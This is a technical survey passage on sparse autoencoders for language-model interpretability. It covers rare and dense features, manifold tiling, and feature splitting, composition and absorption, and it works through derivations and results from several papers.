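The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either present at a fixed strength or absent. When the feature is present, its loss is 1 without a latent. With one latent, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty λ remains, so a second latent doesn't help. The first latent reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), where p_i is the feature's frequency, so the reduction is largest for the most common features. If all features are discrete, N latents are best assigned to the N most frequent features,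 one each. A larger dictionary then represents more features, in order of frequency, much as in the Claude study.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well sparse autoencoders recover known features from artificial data. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents with the correct average L0 of 20. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most frequent features. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a third variant each recovered 7 to 9%.

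So even a dictionary with a place for every feature can miss most of the rare ones. Rarity was not the only problem, because when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but the other three still recovered almost none. The test is also hard, since k × ln(N/k) is about 101, slightly more than the number of dimensions. For most released dictionaries, the number of dimensions is at least twice k × ln(N/k).

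### Curved features that use up many latents

Some features seem to have more than one dimension. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week as points around a loop, and temperatures, ages and colours as smooth curves or surfaces. These shapes are usually called feature manifolds.

An autoencoder can benefit from adding many latents to a single manifold. For example, suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1 and four latents point right, up, left and down. To reconstruct the point halfway between right and up, the autoencoder needs two activations of 0.71, for an L1 penalty of 1.41. With a fifth latent pointing straight at that point, it needs only one activation of 1, for a penalty of 1. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle, the autoencoders covered it with more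 and more latents, each active on a smaller arc, which they call tiling. The loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of latents.

Tiling a circular feature with more latents competes with finding rare features. If the circle is present on 1% of tokens and one more latent would lower its loss by 0.01 on those tokens, that latent lowers the average loss by 0.0001 per token. Using the latent for a discrete feature present on 1 token in 20,000 would lower the average loss by at most 0.00005, assuming a reduction of at most 1 when the feature is present. The latent therefore goes to the circle instead of the rare feature.

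How far this goes depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies fall as p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β as it gets more latents. A small β means that extra latents continue to help for a long time. At the best distribution, moving one latent from one feature to another must not lower the total loss, so p_i × n_i^−(1+β) has to be the same for every feature. This gives

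n_i ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β < α, the exponent is below −1 and the sum over all features converges. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger has latents for only about 25 times as many features. If β > α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.

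A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all went to the manifold. (The equal-savings rule gives about the same numbers for β = 0.05.)

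### Whether tiling is a problem in practice

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because the true values of α and β are unknown. To estimate α, they measured how firing frequency falls with rank between the 100th and 10,000th most common latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, and found exponents of −0.74 and −0.57. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, and β could not be smaller than α. Either way, latent frequencies may differ a lot from feature frequencies, especially if tiling occurs.

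Their estimates of β depend on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was roughly 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic, since a feature can presumably be present more or less strongly, and say it is probably the best argument that manifolds do not cause the problem.

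Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction, but few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries examined had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary where these were investigated, all of the neighbours were dead.

Bhalla and colleagues have since studied real manifolds by training five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and counting the latents needed to reconstruct each manifold. Each took more latents than the few needed to span its dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that followed the decade. The latents overlapped and were partly redundant, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

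This makes it less likely that autoencoders use only two latents per dimension, as in the toy experiments, but it falls far short of showing that one manifold takes up 97% of the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure what share of all latents is used for manifolds, or whether those latents would otherwise have represented rarer features.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

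Dense latents, usually defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are at the other end of the distribution. A larger dictionary doesn't seem to get rid of them. Gao and colleagues examined GPT-2 small dictionaries of several sizes and found the same two densest latents in each. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly later in the text, while the other was active on about 35% and fired more strongly near the beginning.

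The usual sparsity penalties allow dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an L0 penalty controls only the average firing frequency. A latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 5,000 latents that each fire on 1 token in 10,000. They added a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency. It removed nearly all the dense latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, with slightly worse reconstruction at the same L0. But they were not sure this was an improvement, because the dense latents might have been meaningful, or the new penalty might just have split each one into several rarer latents that were equally hard to interpret.

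In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) give evidence that many dense latents are meaningful. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder from the model's activation vectors, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still had dense ones. If dense latents were only an accident of training, they should have appeared in both cases.

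Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can vary in either direction from a middle value. Gao and colleagues had also seen such pairs, but suspected that training had failed and that one latent was cancelling out false activations of the other. The retraining experiment favours Sun and colleagues' interpretation, at least for Gemma.

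Sun and colleagues explained some of the dense latents. Some track how far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, affect how certain the model is about the next token, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group seems to represent what the current text is about, so the meaning of these latents changes from one text to another. For example, one pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

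Dense latents take up little of the dictionary but account for a lot of the L0. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents for initial letters in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. These were 20% of the layer's dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. Each dense latent fires on at least 10% of tokens, so together they add more than 10 to the average L0. Adding as much with latents that each fire once in a billion tokens would take more than 10 billion of them.

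### The "dark matter" conjecture

Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) that most features may be too rare for anyone to find. The largest Claude dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would imply at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary had captured, or more than a billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter because researchers might see their influence without being able to observe them directly.

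Olah offered this as a conjecture, in notes that Anthropic asked readers to treat like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting. Its weak point is inferring which features Claude has from what it can answer. Claude may represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee shops, a neighbourhood and a name, just as two latents can identify New York City. In that case, the number of places Claude can describe is weak evidence of how many features it has.

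Olah also noted that rare features matter less individually because they seldom occur. They could still matter collectively, because if Zipf's law holds and the threshold is about 1/N, the features ranked between 12 million and 1.2 billion would add ln(100), or about 4.6, to the average number of features active per token.

Since then, nobody seems to have tested the conjecture at the scale it requires. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all would take much more computing power than was used to train Claude. The more recent public releases compared earlier are smaller, with at most about a million latents.

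*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used "dark matter" in a different sense, for whatever part of the activation vectors an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The paper split this error into a part that a linear function of the activation vector can predict and a remainder. When dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the remainder stayed about constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2. It also seemed to contain fewer features not yet represented by a latent, since autoencoders trained on it had worse reconstruction and less interpretable latents than those trained on the predictable part. So rare features probably account for only some of the error, and a good part of it may remain even with a very large dictionary.

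An autoencoder can learn rare concepts with less compute if it is trained on text where they are common. If a disease occurs only in medical writing, and medical writing is 1% of general text, the disease appears 100 times as often in medical text as in general text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on 195,000 clinical questions and answers. These explained up to 20% more variance than autoencoders trained on broad data. The method can't produce a complete list of a model's features because someone has to choose the domain first.

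## Feature splitting, composition and absorption

A larger dictionary adds latents for concepts that the smaller one missed, and also splits and recombines concepts that the smaller one already represented.

In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. In composition, one latent represents a frequent combination of features that could each have their own latent. In absorption, a general latent does not fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. The table gives the effect of each in its simplest form, where q is the fraction of tokens on which the composite or more specific latent fires.

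| | N | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting one latent into m narrower ones | rises by m − 1 | unchanged, if the narrow latents never fire together and cover the same tokens | falls, because each direction fits its own cases better |
| Composition of m features in one latent | rises by 1, or stays the same if the composite displaces another latent | falls by (m − 1)q | unchanged if the features always combine in the same proportions |
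| Absorption of a general feature by a specific latent | unchanged | falls by q | unchanged |

Absorption resembles composition in that the specific latent's direction also contains the general feature. But in absorption, the general feature is present whenever the specific one is. A latent for the word "short" and a latent for the combination of "short" and "starts with S" would fire on the same tokens, so absorption needs no extra latent.

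### From one latent to many

The best-known case of splitting involves base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such a string.

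The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One fired more on letters and another fired more on digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much lower scores to digits. Bricken and colleagues think this happens because the tokenizer puts neighbouring digits in the same token, so a token made of digits is followed by something else.

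The third latent took longer to interpret. One clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated it most contained encoded ASCII text, while the top examples for the letter and digit latents did not. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

Splitting also happens in large models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary with 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. The number of alive latents grew at about the same rate, so if every concept had split this fast, the larger dictionaries would have had no latents left for the rarer concepts they added. So San Francisco probably split faster than most concepts.

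Splitting a broad latent lowers the error because each new latent can match its own kind of token more closely. Suppose a broad latent covers two equally common kinds of token, whose activation vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The best single direction lies halfway between them and leaves 5% of each vector's squared length unexplained. Two latents, one for each kind, remove this error.

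A narrow latent can descend from more than one broad latent, so the latents do not form a tree. Bricken and colleagues linked latents from different dictionaries if they had similar activations, starting with three latents for technical writing in the smallest dictionary. In the next dictionary, some of the latents split and others merged.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A classifier can use both to detect the letter. To count such cases, the researchers trained classifiers on a growing number of latents and checked whether an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of true cases detected.) Letters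 were split more often in dictionaries with a lower L0.

### Combinations of features

The earlier example of three colours and three shapes needed either six latents with two active or nine with one active. More generally, suppose every input has a attributes, each with one of v values. A dictionary with one latent for every value has a·v latents and an L0 of a. A dictionary with one latent for every complete combination of values has v^a latents and an L0 of 1.

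In intermediate options, each latent covers a group of b attributes. The next table shows the case where there are six attributes with ten values each, and each value has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, at strength 1.

| Attributes per latent (b) | Latents needed | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2 | 3.46 |
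| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.45 |

All four dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. An L0 penalty is 6λ for the first dictionary and λ for the last. An L1 penalty is also lower for the last, but the difference is smaller. Adding b perpendicular directions of length 1 gives a vector of length √b, so a single latent pointing along it needs an activation of √b, while b separate latents need activations that sum to b.

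If dictionary size were unlimited, the penalty would therefore favour a dictionary of complete combinations. But the number of extra latents needed to reduce L0 rises steeply. Going from 60 latents to 300 halves L0, while halving L0 from 2 to 1 takes another 998,000 latents.

When the dictionary is limited, an autoencoder may use a latent for a combination of common features instead of a rare feature. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) gives the example of a dictionary with three latents for two common features and one rare one, where the third latent may represent the two common features together. With an L0 penalty of λ per active latent, adding a latent for a pair that occurs on a fraction q of tokens lowers the average loss by λq. Adding a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 that occurs on a fraction p lowers it by p(1 − λ). If λ = 0.1, the reduction is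 0.001 for a pair on 1% of tokens and 0.0009 for a feature on 0.1% of tokens, so the autoencoder uses the latent for the pair.

A wider dictionary doesn't necessarily solve this. Till points out that the two common features may combine in varying proportions, and the autoencoder could use the extra latents to represent different proportions. A smaller λ reduces the advantage of learning combinations, but it also weakens the sparsity penalty overall.

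Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on the colour-and-shape example with only two colours and two shapes. A toy network stored these four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Most of the autoencoders they trained on its activation vectors learned combinations such as "green circle", which lie on the diagonals, rather than the individual colours and shapes.

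The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first dataset, the colour and the shape always had the same strength, so every vector lay on a diagonal. A reader objected that such data gives no reason to treat the axes as the true features, and Anders agreed. In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The activations needed for a perfect reconstruction then sum to an average of 1 along the axes and 0.94 along the diagonals, so the L1 penalty favours the diagonals only slightly.

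Anders and colleagues also let the colour or the shape appear alone in 75% of inputs. By the same calculation, the L1 penalty should then favour the true features, whose activations sum to 0.63 on average, against 0.77 for the combinations. More of the autoencoders did find the true features, but some still learned combinations, probably because they had got stuck during training or had traded away some accuracy.

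Anders and colleagues expect the problem to lessen as the number of values grows. With ten colours and ten shapes, each colour appears in 10% of inputs and each pair in only 1%, so a latent for a single pair saves much less. Large dictionaries would then contain latents for combinations mainly when the features occur together unusually often.

### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features that an autoencoder would find if its dictionary were large enough. On this view, the narrowest latents are closest to the language model's features, and a small dictionary summarises those features. Till argues that the narrow latents are mostly composites created by the sparsity penalty. One of his examples is a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which the larger dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues replaced with several latents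 for "the" in particular branches of mathematics.

| | Narrow latents are the true features (Bricken and colleagues) | Narrow latents are composites (Till) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model represents | Many specific features, such as "the" in topology | Fewer, general features, such as "the", "mathematics" and "topology" |
| Why split latents point in similar directions | Similar features promote similar next tokens, so the model gives them similar directions | The latents share a component, such as "the" |
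| Why a small dictionary has one broad latent | It has too few latents to separate the specific features | It has room only for the most common combinations |
| What a larger dictionary adds | The specific features themselves | Rarer and longer combinations |

Both readings predict that wider dictionaries will have narrower latents in tight clusters, so finding such clusters does not decide between them. Bricken and colleagues also observed that the narrow latents promote different next words. The latent for "the" in machine learning promotes words like "dataset" and "classifier", while the one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". This difference does not decide between the readings either, because directions in a one-layer model affect the next-token scores almost linearly. The sum of a direction for "the" and one for "machine learning" would therefore promote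 much the same words as the narrow latent.

Till proposed adding a penalty on the similarity between latents' directions. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should barely worsen reconstruction and should produce latents for the separate parts. A reader of his post tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0, which is mildly encouraging, but the reader did not report whether the new latents were more basic. The penalty did not help in the toy model of Anders and colleagues, where the four diagonals are already as far apart as the four axes.

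If the composite reading is right, the direction for "the in mathematical prose" should also be a sum of the directions for its parts. Leask and colleagues have since decomposed latents in roughly this way by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions. Such a sum does not prove that the language model treats the parts separately, though. Testing this would require changing the parts and the combination inside the model and checking whether later layers respond to the combination in a way that the parts do not explain.

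Some of the better evidence comes from cases where the right answer is known. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The model represents whether the name it should produce came first or second, a property with only two values. At one attention head, the paper's autoencoders spread this property over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common, and the sets hardly overlapped.

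Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders with different random starting points or different training sentences produced latents that were more similar than chance would predict, so overfitting to random details of the training data can't be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that the split latents play distinct causal roles in the model and found none.

Makelov and colleagues also generated artificial data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with one latent for each cloud, even with unlimited data. The extra latents presumably reduce the loss by reconstructing the random scatter within each cloud. An autoencoder can therefore split two features into hundreds of latents even when the data contains no finer features.

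*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting has no natural stopping point under an L1 penalty. As with the circular feature earlier, one latent pointing at a vector needs less total activation than two that add up to it. So if latents are unlimited, the lowest loss comes from a dictionary in which each distinct direction in the data has its own latent and L0 is at most 1. Vectors very close to the decoder's bias need no latent.

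This counts against the literal form of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, because an unlimited dictionary would eventually list the data rather than the model's features. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The widest GPT-2 dictionary of Leask and colleagues still had an L0 of about 44. Splitting might also be useful at some stage long before the limit.

But the objection does not prove Till right. Dorrell also finds that sparse, independent features satisfy his conditions for an optimum, so the six-latent dictionary for colours and shapes may be stable once training reaches it. And a language model may really have a feature for "the" in topology. The number of latents a concept splits into is weak evidence of how many features the model has for it, because splitting can lower the training loss whether or not finer features exist.

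### How a general latent develops gaps

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1. Every token for "short" starts with S, so it has the activation vector w₁ + w₂. Another word such as "sun" has just w₁, if we ignore its other features. Chanin and colleagues compare two ways of representing these tokens:

| | "sun" (x = w₁) | "short" (x = w₁ + w₂) |
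|---|---|---|
| Without absorption: latent directions w₁ and w₂ | latent 1 fires | latents 1 and 2 fire |
| With absorption: latent directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂ | latent 1 fires | only latent 2 fires |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but with absorption one fewer latent fires on "short", so L0 falls by the frequency of that word. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by giving latent 1 the template w₁ − w₂, which scores 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short".

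The saving from a single word is tiny, but there is a similar saving for every word that starts with S and has its own latent. The "starts with S" latent could stop firing on these words one by one, until it fired only on words too rare to have their own latent.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy experiment with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature appeared only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating whenever the specific feature was present, while the two unrelated features were unaffected.

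Absorption can also be partial. If the strength of the general feature varies, the specific latent can't match it exactly, so the general latent still fires weakly and makes up the difference. In one example, the general latent fired at 0.22 when it should have fired at 1.00. Partial absorption can also occur when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When this happened 5% of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 on a token that had both features.

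The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated features, happens when the autoencoder has too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it also happens when too few latents are active on each token.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value they could check for every token. They gave the model a few examples, asked it for a word's first letter, and took the activation vector at the word itself. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled vectors to predict the first letter. For each letter, they searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, for the latent most similar to the probe.

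No dictionary did as well as the probe. First-letter latents were usually right when they fired at a low L0 but missed many words, while those at a high L0 missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results also varied by letter.

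One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the general latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the probe direction.

That contribution affected the model's output. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

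This is good evidence of absorption in one latent. To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted such a word as absorption if one latent, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other. The absorption rate is the number of words counted as absorption divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

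Average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. This makes sense because a wider dictionary has more latents for particular words that can take over from the general latent, and a lower L0 means more pressure to silence it. Smaller tests on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B also found absorption, including in TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty but still limit how many latents fire.

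The exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the trend. Chanin and colleagues consider them underestimates, because the method misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature. But Shi and colleagues point out that the rates depend on thresholds set by hand and that nobody has estimated how many of the counted cases are false positives. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. Spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption, since a word's first letter never changes and common words often have their own latents.

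Absorption matters most to people who want to use a latent as a detector. Someone who sees the "starts with S" latent fire correctly on many examples has no reason to suspect that it fails to fire on "short". A latent for deception could have similar gaps, and the examples on which it fires most strongly would not reveal them. Composition can cause the same problem, because a latent for deception in business emails may fire in place of the general one.

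### Why optimal dictionaries avoid parent and child latents

Shi and colleagues note that Chanin and colleagues' derivation compares only dictionaries from one family. It shows that absorption gives a lower loss than separate latents for the two features, but not that the best dictionary overall would have absorption. It also lets a direction grow longer without a penalty, although most autoencoders fix or penalise the length.

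Dorrell's result is more general. He considers dictionaries with directions of fixed length, trained with an L1 penalty, and assumes each vector gets its best possible code. At an optimum, no latent fires only when another one does. For example, the dictionary cannot have both a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs and a "labrador" latent that fires only on labradors.

To see why, suppose it did. Call the activations p for "dog" and c for "labrador", and the directions w_p and w_c. Now lower p by a small amount εc and add εw_p to the labrador direction. This is always possible, because "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is. The reconstruction stays the same:

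(p − εc)w_p + c(w_c + εw_p) = p·w_p + c·w_c

The dog activation has fallen by εc. The labrador direction has become longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Shrinking it back to length 1 raises the labrador activation by about εc cos θ. The sum of the activations therefore falls by about εc(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the two directions are identical. The loss can still go down, so the dictionary was not at an optimum.

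The dictionary can either split "dog" into separate breeds or keep a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell therefore treats the second case, absorption, as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". This would explain why a larger dictionary often has latents for letters and digits in base64 but none for base64 in general. It also means that a missing general latent is not evidence that the language model lacks the general feature.

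Dorrell tested his condition on an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, he found no violations among the 3,700 latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because a pair such as "labrador" and "dog" can pass if "labrador" fires strongly without "dog" on a single token. The test can detect violations, though, and he found some on French and German Wikipedia, on computer code and on activations from other layers. Most were pairs in which one latent fired only when the other did.

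Since the loss favors absorption, changing the width or L0 can reduce absorption but is unlikely to remove it. Some newer methods, such as Matryoshka training, change the loss instead.

### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" in almost the opposite sense, for cases where a general latent such as "fruit" remains and the latents for apples, bananas and pears disappear.

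They assume that each specific feature is the sum of a shared direction v of length 1 and its own perpendicular part of length α. If k of these features are present, the dictionary can use k specific latents, which gives no error and a penalty of λk. Or it can use a single general latent, which leaves an error of α²k and costs λ. The general latent is cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 for two features and approaches 0.25 as the number of features grows. When only one specific feature is present, the general latent is never the better choice, because both options use one latent and the specific one has no error. The formula is therefore of little use for explaining the first-letter experiments, where each token has one first letter and usually one word identity.

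In simulations, the predicted threshold was accurate to within 15% in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the simulations compared the same two options. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the artificial data, 12 of 16 matched the prediction closely. The other four kept the general latent along with latents for the specific parts.

The evidence from a real language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues' first test on Pythia-160m, which they had specified in advance, failed, with a correlation of +0.41 when the theory required −0.6 or lower. They traced this to the number of words in each family and developed a new measure, which compares how closely latents match the general and the specific directions. On word families not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. But they used a different version of the measure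 for each layer, and the effect was weaker in layer 9 and absent in layer 3. In layer 6, adding the general direction to the model's activations had exactly the same median effect on its predictions as adding a specific one, so the experiment can't show that the model uses "fruit" separately from "apple".

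## Whether any dictionary size is the right one

A small dictionary has no latents for rarer concepts, and a large one splits and recombines the common ones. There might still be some size at which the latents are the language model's features. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical. The set would have to be unique, so that another training run would find the same units, and complete, covering everything the model represents. Its units would also have to be indivisible, like "blue" and "square" rather than "blue square".

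Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a set of latents that is complete, indivisible and unique. They present strong evidence against completeness and weaker evidence against indivisibility. Most of the evidence on uniqueness comes from other studies, and it is mixed.

### Completeness and stitching

If a small dictionary were complete, a larger one could only describe the same information with more latents. Leask and colleagues tested this by "stitching", which means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction changes. Each latent keeps its own encoder template, so it fires on the same tokens as before. For dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small, they proceeded as follows:

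1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction.
2. If the cosine between them is below 0.7, call the larger dictionary's latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller dictionary one by one.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary with a cosine above 0.7. For each linked group, take out the old latents and put in the new ones.

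Leask and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.7 by looking at the data, but a short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let r be the part of x that the smaller dictionary fails to reconstruct. Inserting a latent with direction w and activation a changes the squared error from ‖r‖² to

‖r − aw‖² = ‖r‖² − 2a(r · w) + a²

The error therefore falls only if r · w > a/2, so the smaller dictionary must have been missing more than half of what the new latent supplies. If the closest latent in the smaller dictionary has a cosine of c with w and fires at the best possible strength, then r · w = a(1 − c²), which exceeds a/2 when c is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

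The best threshold for two Gemma Scope dictionaries was 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.41 if three perpendicular latents in the smaller dictionary each cover an equal part of w, but nobody seems to have checked whether this explains the best threshold.

In the GPT-2 pair, 657 (43%) of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents were novel. Inserting all of them into the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half the improvement.

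One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's squared error exceeds the larger one's by 0.77 on tokens where this latent is active and by 0.48 where it is inactive. Averaged over all 657 novel latents, the gap is also larger on tokens where the latent is active.

Chance differences between training runs can't explain most of this. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so only about 6% would have counted as novel.

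With a cosine threshold, though, a latent that combines features the dictionary already represents can be counted as new. A latent for three equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them. Inserting it into a dictionary that already represents all three would raise the error, so the measured errors are better evidence than the count of 657. However, inserting latents also raised L0, and more active latents tend to lower the error anyway. The "make sure" comparison avoids this problem because it uses the two original dictionaries unchanged.

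Swapping the reconstruction latents lowered L0 on average. Most single swaps slightly increased the error, but all the swaps together reduced it, so either a few helped a lot or they worked better in combination. Leask and colleagues repeated both steps for each doubling up to 12,288 latents and got similar results.

Each of these dictionaries is incomplete compared with the next larger one. This does not prove that every dictionary must be incomplete, but nobody seems to have trained one large enough to be complete. The GPT-2 error was still falling at 98,304 latents, and the largest Claude dictionary had no latents for many London boroughs.

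### Indivisibility and meta-autoencoders

Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are another autoencoder's latent directions rather than activation vectors.

A meta-autoencoder with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active for each direction, explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would cover only about 5% of a random vector with 768 dimensions, although a trained dictionary would do somewhat better.

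The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents stand for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The link to Californian cities seems more like an association than a part of the concept.

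To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly 73% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. This shows that the meta-latents are related to the latent, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers were random latents, so knowing the general topic was often enough. The explanations of the meta-latents were also based partly on explanations of the latents they were active on, which could include the correct latent.

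The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary can therefore be approximated as sums of latents from a small one.

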